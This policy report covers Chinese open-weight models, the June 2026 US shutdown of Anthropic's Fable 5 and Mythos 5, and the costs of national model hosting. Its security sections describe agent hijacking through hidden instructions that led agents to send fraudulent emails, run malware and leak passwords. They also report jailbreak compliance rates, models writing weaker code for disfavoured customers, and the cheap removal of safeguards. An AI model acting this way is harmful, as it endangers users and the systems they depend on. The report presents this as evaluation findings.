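It is unclear how many start-ups build on Chinese models. DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending suppliers in June (Shen, 2026, *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI*), but a company can trend even if it started with very few customers. A widely repeated claim that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models began as one venture capitalist's rough estimate.

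### Africa and Southeast Asia

*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency. Open weights help with all three because developers pay no usage fees, don't need a foreign company's API and can retrain the model for a local language.

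Munga's main example is Sunflower, a model for Uganda's many languages. Its developer, Sunbird AI, built it on Qwen 3 but has used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The small Gemma models cost about the same to train and need less computing power to run. They also fit on a phone and can handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better. One project is too little evidence to generalize about Africa, but Sunbird's move to Gemma shows that building on Qwen need not tie a developer to Alibaba. Sunbird still had its own language data and could use it to train another model.

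AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on open models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. The region's languages make up only a small part of most American models' training text, so starting from a model that already handles many of them saves a national programme a lot of work. AI Singapore also kept its version built on Google's Gemma available.

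Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, as Rai notes, which gives it a reach that other Chinese labs lack. These customers use the same family of models as Sunbird and AI Singapore, but they depend on Alibaba's servers.

### Military and government use

China's national AI plan of 2017 called for both military and civilian uses of AI, and the government's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 set targets for AI in public services and government. There is little evidence of what AI Chinese forces use, although plans and purchase notices are easy to find.

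In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen tenders issued that year by bodies of the People's Liberation Army mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Qwen. A US official had told the agency in June that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and defence industry, a count that covers more organisations. Tenders show what units wanted to buy, but neither count shows whether suppliers delivered working systems or whether soldiers use them. Reuters could not establish whether all the systems it found had been built.

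Somewhat stronger evidence comes from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. In February 2025 it presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks on its own. The vehicle exists, but a manufacturer's presentation does not prove that the army has put it into service. A mention of DeepSeek in a tender also does not show that the company took part, because its licence lets any contractor anywhere use the weights without asking. The US official alleged direct help from DeepSeek but published no evidence.

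Western governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's own app and website. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices a few days later, and several American states, including Texas, have similar bans. The main concern is that the app sends what users type to servers in China. An agency can avoid that problem by running the model's weights on its own machines, but other risks remain. US government testers found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber attacks than comparable American ones. Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops* that Chinese models may also censor political topics.

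### Does use abroad make Chinese models better?

Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that wide adoption is valuable to a country even if its models trail the frontier. It describes two feedback loops.

The first is digital. Labs publish models, developers worldwide adapt them, and Chinese labs build on the results and on each other's work. In late 2025, for example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video captioner that ByteDance had made from one of Alibaba's models.

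The second is in manufacturing, where cheap open models let companies use AI for jobs such as inspecting products. This work generates data that isn't on the internet, which improves the next model and makes it useful for more jobs. Small models are enough for much of this, so American controls on advanced chips barely affect it. Luong concludes that China could gain a lasting industrial advantage while remaining behind at the frontier.

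A downloaded model need not send any data back to its developer. When a German factory runs Qwen on its own server, the inspection images stay in Germany, and Alibaba may not even know that the factory exists. The Chinese developer also gets no data when customers use its model through an American host, unless the host agrees to share it. The developer could collect data directly only through its own app, API or cloud, subject to its terms and local law.

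The first loop needs no private data because it runs on published models and methods. But American labs can download the same derivatives, and Cursor built on Kimi without releasing its improved version. Chinese labs gain from the exchange only to the extent that they learn from public work faster than others do.

Luong's argument for the second loop relies mainly on factories inside China, where the state can encourage companies to pool the data they collect. The government has set up a national registry for public data and lets companies record data as an asset in their accounts. Two Chinese robotics companies, AgiBot and Fourier, have published training data. Foreign downloads play little part in this argument, so readers can learn almost nothing about the second loop's strength from a world map of Qwen users.

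Even within China, there is little evidence that factory data reaches model developers and helps them build better general models. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where AI trained on camera data cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. The factory benefited from its own data, but the example doesn't show a developer using that data to improve a general model. Luong also reports that China's data security law limits sharing, and that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". The missing evidence is a case in which a lab trained a model on data from many factories and it then outperformed an otherwise identical model at factories that had supplied no data.

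## What happened when Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on the market, became unavailable to all customers on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch. The US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell quickly enough which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

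### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyber attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in its Project Glasswing, who used it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

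On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required a licence for any export of the two models and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

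That evening the company announced that it disagreed with the directive but was complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that withdrawing models over flaws this narrow would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

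The administration gave a different account. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, described the flaw as grave and said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said they turned to export controls only when the company refused.

Anthropic later tested other models and reported that all of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order denied foreign attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

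### Eighteen days of negotiation

On 14 June, more than 80 cyber security executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

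Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, 9to5Mac reported. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before.

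| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with wider access to follow |

It was less clear when foreign partners would get Mythos 5 back. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore their access, although the licence requirement no longer applied.

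### How one letter could impose a licence requirement

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. It normally controls a technology for every company by adding it to a public list. BIS can move much faster by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, and the government doesn't publish the letter.

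BIS had used such letters fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic instead covered an online service and applied to every foreign person.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

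The military-intelligence regulation fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied worldwide and covered ordinary civilians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the government some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

### Is using a model an export?

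When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the server. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Under American law, technology can be exported without crossing a border. If a company in California hands controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, this is a "deemed export" to India. The rule applies only if the company releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's reply does not release it, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not in itself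 a release.

The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology. But Rozenshtein points out that excluding these employees could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

For ordinary users, the government could argue that distillation makes access a slow form of release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters this by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source this way, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If that laborious reconstruction doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

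Rozenshtein considers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyber attacks can be such an item. A reply that explains how to carry out an attack might therefore be controlled technology, and the provider clearly releases it to the user. This could justify blocking dangerous replies, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the safeguards could not reliably stop those replies. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

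Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. The bill was still pending in June. Its supporters would have had little reason to propose it if existing law already covered such use, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

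The courts have not settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future commerce secretary could send a similar letter and make the same legal argument.

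### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration had chosen a narrower and more public method. In addition to restricting chips, its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have been far below that limit even if it had been a closed American model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, this gives

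6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25,

or about a tenth of the threshold.

The framework exempted weights that developers had already published, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. Withholding a model achieves little if people can download a better one. The exemption also meant that each stronger open-weight release from China could have freed more American models from the licence requirement.

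The framework sorted countries into three tiers, which mattered most for access to chips. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that 18 close allies received preferential access, while countries under an arms embargo faced almost total restriction. All others faced caps on the computing power they could import. Several American allies were in this middle tier and objected strongly.

In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the framework because it "would have stifled American innovation". The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats the framework as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the Commerce Department had no working rule on model weights by June 2026, which probably made a letter to one company more attractive.

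The framework would not have caused the June shutdown even if it had stayed in force, because it controlled transfers of model weights, which Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive. It also gave companies a numerical threshold to plan around. Lutnick's order had no threshold and went further than the framework, which his own administration had called burdensome.

### Who lost access

The order was aimed at foreign users, including cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Americans lost access to the models too. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

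The damage was probably small for most customers, though Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, hardly long enough for a hospital to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored only four or five points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, a difference few people would notice in everyday work.

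The approved users of Mythos 5 had a harder problem. Anthropic rated it above every other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so they had no equal model to switch to. These users were few, but they included organisations that protect systems many people depend on.

### What contracts covered

Customers could expect little help from their contracts. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveyed the standard terms of 20 generative AI services. Three days after the shutdown, the law firm Bristows drew on it in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) and concluded that most suppliers' terms put the whole risk of such an order on the customer. Many terms let the supplier suspend the service when the law requires it. They also often treat a government order as *force majeure*, an outside event that excuses the supplier from providing the service,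 while the customer usually still has to pay.

A large customer can negotiate better terms, such as proper notice, the right to leave without a penalty, or a lower fee while it has to use a weaker model. These would reduce the harm from a shutdown but could not end one, because no contract can oblige a company to break the law. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 in its complaint, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but it sued the government, the only party that could restore access.

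Moving to a supplier in another country might not bring better terms. The survey by Michels and colleagues also covers Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Ordinary business continuity plans don't help much either, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, because they are designed for a supplier that fails, and Anthropic's servers worked throughout.

### How allies reacted

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, the following week. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He urged the United States not to keep the best AI for itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access. As a precaution, France would spend more on its own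 AI industry.

According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), Macron also discussed with other leaders and AI companies how "trusted partners" might deploy the most advanced models. The exemption of 26 June did use a list of trusted partners, but Anthropic described those approved for Mythos 5 as American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, so allied governments had to wait.

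Other European politicians drew broader conclusions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

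Most of these people had held their views since before the shutdown. The European Commission had published a large package of proposals on technological independence on 3 June, nine days earlier. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe's dependence was something people had "always known, but never really felt". The shutdown made the argument more urgent and gave politicians who already wanted European models a vivid example.

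### Can Washington withdraw any American model at will?

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concluded that the United States could withhold access "at will", as many governments feared. It predicted that some countries would turn to Chinese models in response.

The speed of the shutdown and the lack of published criteria support this view. BIS could have announced technical thresholds under a temporary category on its control list, as Mayer Brown suggests, and developers would then have known which models were at risk. Instead, Washington cut off access to an Anthropic model three days after launch, even though the government had reportedly approved it. If consulting officials beforehand doesn't protect a developer, its foreign customers can hardly predict when they will lose access.

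The government may not need a formal order to restrict access to a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and by the second week of July it was selling GPT-5.6 models to the public. But a foreign customer waiting for the model would have been shut out just as under a licence requirement.

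However, the government dropped the controls after 18 days, which makes them look more like a damaging emergency measure than a routine tool. Rozenshtein thought from the start that Washington would want a quick settlement, because a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published an essay calling foreign doubts about American suppliers justified. Those doubts harm the United States slowly, as customers sign contracts elsewhere, and an official worried about a cyber attack tomorrow may give that harm little weight.

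The June order also followed a feud between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. A federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company, according to *Who pulls the plug?* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. If the feud explains the order, customers of Google or OpenAI have less to fear from this precedent, but they still have to consider whether their supplier might fall out with its government.

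*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests a more innocent explanation, that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and used export control because it was the only legal tool available. Export controls naturally restrict foreigners, so the order need not reflect any wish to cut Europe off. This is plausible, and it fits with Americans losing the models too. However, motives mainly affect how often Washington will do this. A British agency that loses its best tool for finding software flaws is equally exposed whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

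The shutdown may have been short because it also harmed Americans. American companies and security experts wanted Fable 5 back for their own reasons and began lobbying within two days. If Anthropic could have checked its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, and domestic pressure would probably have been weaker. American developers now have a good reason to build such checks, which would let them keep most of their domestic revenue during the next order. The checks would also make it easier for a government to cut off only foreigners.

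"Any model, at will" therefore overstates the government's power. Lutnick's legal grounds depended on advanced capabilities that a foreign military could use, and they would be hard to apply to a small model that summarises documents. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout. But the government has shown that it can cut off the strongest models within hours, and no court has ruled that it may not. A firm that uses one of these models to draft contracts can manage with an older one for 18 days, but a national cyber agency might not be able to, and it has no assurance that the next withdrawal will be as short.

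## Does a downloadable model free a country from dependence?

A ministry that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers cannot lose it overnight the way Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. But it has to buy the hardware, find people to run it, and work with a model whose makers are subject to Chinese law. For routine office work, the benefit often outweighs these drawbacks. A downloaded model helps much less with work that needs the best model available, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

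### What changes at each layer

Suppose a finance ministry uses an American API to summarise tax rulings, draft letters and write software, then moves all this work to Kimi K3 running on the ministry's own machines.

| Layer | American API | Downloaded Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the current model | The developer or Washington can end it within hours | Nobody can end it from a distance |
| Price | The supplier can raise it | Depends on the ministry's own hardware, power and staff |
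| Queries and documents | Pass through foreign servers | Stay inside the ministry if it controls the model's network access |
| Chips | The supplier buys them | The ministry buys them, mostly under American export law |
| Maintenance | Mostly the supplier's job | The ministry's job |
| Next version | Arrives whether the ministry wants it or not | Arrives only if Moonshot publishes it |
| Political slant and safeguards | The supplier decides | Moonshot decides, but the ministry can make changes |

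The ministry is safe from losing access to the model only if it keeps its own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights locally, with enough hardware to run them, because a state can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as an API. According to reports they cite, the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. If a country uses Kimi through an American cloud, the US government could therefore cut it off from both its main supplier and its fallback.

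Moonshot cannot raise the price of a copy the ministry already has, but it can change the terms for the next one. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A ministry would probably not count as a large commercial user, but a company that hosts the model for it might.

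Running the model locally means the ministry doesn't send its questions abroad, but an agent with internet access can still send files out, by mistake or because an attacker tricked it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving agents narrow permissions, separating them from other parts of the network, and keeping logs detailed enough to spot one that is out of control. These precautions also apply to American models.

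When the ministry used the API, the supplier provided the chips and engineers. Now the ministry needs its own. Under the rule of November 2026, exporters generally need a licence to send advanced American chips to a ministry in Malaysia or Brazil. The ministry also has to update the software, fix faults and filter dangerous requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a think tank's submission on European policy, argues that the leading providers' advantage lies increasingly in such services, not in the weights. It reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each European vacancy for advanced AI engineers. That figure covers people who can develop leading models. Running a finished model takes less expertise, but a ministry would often compete with private companies for the same staff.

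### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, the weights take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need ten H200s, with only about 10 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs room for its cache, which grows with the number of users and the length of their documents. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so two servers are a more realistic minimum. Their 16 chips have about 2,260 gigabytes, which leaves about 860 for the cache and other working memory. If one long job used 10 gigabytes of cache, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ministry could run about 80 such jobs at once.

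Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely connected accelerators, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. On 64 H200s, the weights would fill less than a sixth of the memory. The remaining memory would let many people use the model at once. Spreading the weights across more chips would also make answers faster, because each chip would read fewer weights per token.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster in 2026 at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Such a cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, Kimi K3 would cost:

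| Set-up | Accelerators | Hardware | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for the weights | 10 | $0.3–0.5 million | 13–18 kW |
| Two full servers | 16 | $0.5–0.8 million | 21–29 kW |
| Moonshot's recommended minimum | 64 | $1.9–3.2 million | 83–115 kW |
| The recommended minimum, with a complete spare | 128 | $3.8–6.4 million | 166–230 kW |

A ministry would probably pay more per chip than a company ordering 100,000. It could save money by keeping one spare server instead of a complete second set of servers, but a power cut or network fault could then stop the whole service.

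The 64-chip set-up would cost about $0.6 million to $0.95 million a year before staff, with the upfront cost spread over four years and electricity assumed to cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In July, Kimi K3 cost 94 cents per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, so the same money would buy 630,000 to a million such tasks a year, or 2,500 to 4,000 every working day. A ministry with less work than that would be paying extra for its independence, and might do better with a smaller model such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which at one byte per parameter takes up about half the memory of a single eight-chip server.

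### Running models and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish two kinds of sovereignty. A state has inference sovereignty if it can run capable models on infrastructure it controls, and training sovereignty if it can make such models itself. They estimate that inference sovereignty costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the prices above, a deployment of 2,000 accelerators, the size DeepSeek mentions in its launch notice, would cost $60 million to $100 million, which is within that range.

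A state can also fine-tune an open-weight model for its own languages for less than $10 million per model. Testing models and training people to run them costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Woodward and Rogoyski describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Training sovereignty costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for each frontier model by late 2027, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The state would then have to keep spending to stay at the frontier, because a model can fall behind in months. They compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo because the United States could deny others its GPS signal, though a navigation system stays useful for decades.

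Training an older kind of model costs much less. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, a state could spend less than $10 million in 2026 to match a 2023 model whose developer had paid tens of millions for training. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Such a model may be enough for a ministry that needs letters drafted, but downloading one is cheaper than training it.

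### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

The best-known security test of Chinese models is more than a year old. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025. The evaluation covered R1, an updated R1 and V3.1.

CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With it, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and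 the American models with 8 per cent.

Later test results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. An automated system that kept refining its attacks needed more attempts for GLM-5.2 than for other open-weight models, but fewer than for American closed models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks to build a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop such work either.

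The 2025 results apply to DeepSeek's models of that time, and GLM-5.2, also from a Chinese developer, did considerably better. A ministry therefore needs results for the exact model it plans to use. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so its findings should apply fairly well to a ministry doing the same. The American models in these tests had extra filters that their developers add to the service. A ministry that hosts a model itself would have to build its own filters.

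### Political slant

In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading CCP narratives as the American models. CAISI extended the test to more languages in December 2025 and found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A Mexican ministry working in Spanish would therefore see little of this slant, while a school in Singapore that taught in Chinese might see a good deal.

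A model's answers can depend on the subject as well as the language. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that all six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English, while MiniMax M2 scored five in Chinese and six in English. Deciding which answers are correct is partly a political judgement, but the scores of zero show that some models follow Beijing's position very closely.

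The same model can also give different answers depending on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. On sensitive American subjects, both versions answered much like the other models. A ministry that tries a model on a cloud service before downloading it may therefore find that its own copy gives different answers.

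This matters little for extracting figures from invoices, but more for writing a history textbook, a news summary or a diplomatic briefing, where a reader may not notice what the model has left out.

### Weaker code for some customers

More worryingly, a model might write less secure software for people Beijing dislikes. In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials with four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. In some trials, it told the model that the code was for a US government agency. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that this made three of the four Chinese models write more vulnerable code. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was the worst, with a vulnerability score 130 per cent higher than for a neutral customer. Kimi K2.5 showed no such effect, and Claude's code became more secure.

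Booz Allen found no deliberate backdoors and no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Training data shaped by Chinese censorship might produce the same pattern by accident. The company sells security services to the US government and recommends banning the models from government use, so independent replication of its findings is important.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for different customers and then attacked the results. The services were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. For a Hong Kong democracy group, they were 28 per cent more likely to let users read each other's secrets.

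These effects are much smaller than Booz Allen's figure for Qwen3-Coder, although the two tests measured different things. Hirundo's samples were modest, since 190 services per customer are barely enough to distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 60. But Hirundo ran its own copy of the model, so the flaw was in the weights rather than in something Alibaba added to its service, and hosting the model locally would not remove it.

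Retraining might remove the model's political slant. When Hirundo altered the weights to do this, all three gaps it had measured disappeared, and the model still produced working programs as often as before on ten other tasks. Hirundo was testing its own product, but it published the altered weights, so others can check the results. Customers could not alter a closed American model this way.

Ministries outside the United States also need to know whether their own names trigger the effect, because both tests looked mainly at American and Chinese customers. A ministry in Nairobi could run a similar comparison itself and leave its name out of prompts. Whichever model it uses, it should have people or other software check the code before using it.

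### Safeguards anyone can remove

Anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing time, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that thousands of such altered models are already on Hugging Face.

Attackers can use the published weights against the ministry whether or not the ministry downloads the model. The House report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Staying with an American API would not have protected the banks from that attacker.

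Weaker safeguards can even help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the logs because the work looked like hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026).

### Where national models come from

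The Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 per cent of these projects have a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners are American. This means an American partner is involved in a little more than half of all the projects.

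In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) looks more closely at the 50 projects that build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 start from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, and four do both. Some of the 23 that adapt a model use more than one, for a total of 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of these, models from the French company Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six, and Alibaba's Qwen for five.

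Governments thus relied much more on American open weights than on Chinese ones, at least up to the end of 2025, when the data stop. The data therefore predate the June shutdown and Kimi K3. Qwen was already gaining, with one new national project in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Chavez calculated that at this rate Chinese models could be the starting point for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027.

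But the supply of new open models may shrink from both American and Chinese companies. Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for publication in its current form, and Alibaba now keeps its flagship closed. Beijing has drafted export rules that could affect later Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China might restrict its companies' releases if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

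Mistral offers an alternative that neither Washington nor Beijing controls directly. It publishes the weights of some models, and national projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on them. However, the Centre for Future Generations says Mistral's models are six to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones and cost more per token. No new national project in the index has chosen Mistral since Poland's in February 2025, though Morocco has since agreed to develop models with the company. Mistral would give a European ministry a supplier under European law, but Morocco would still have a foreign supplier. Both would probably still run the models on American chips.

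### Four national strategies

Most countries with AI programmes of their own are trying to reduce some kinds of dependence while accepting others. Woodward and Rogoyski describe several, including these four:

| Place | Main choice | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
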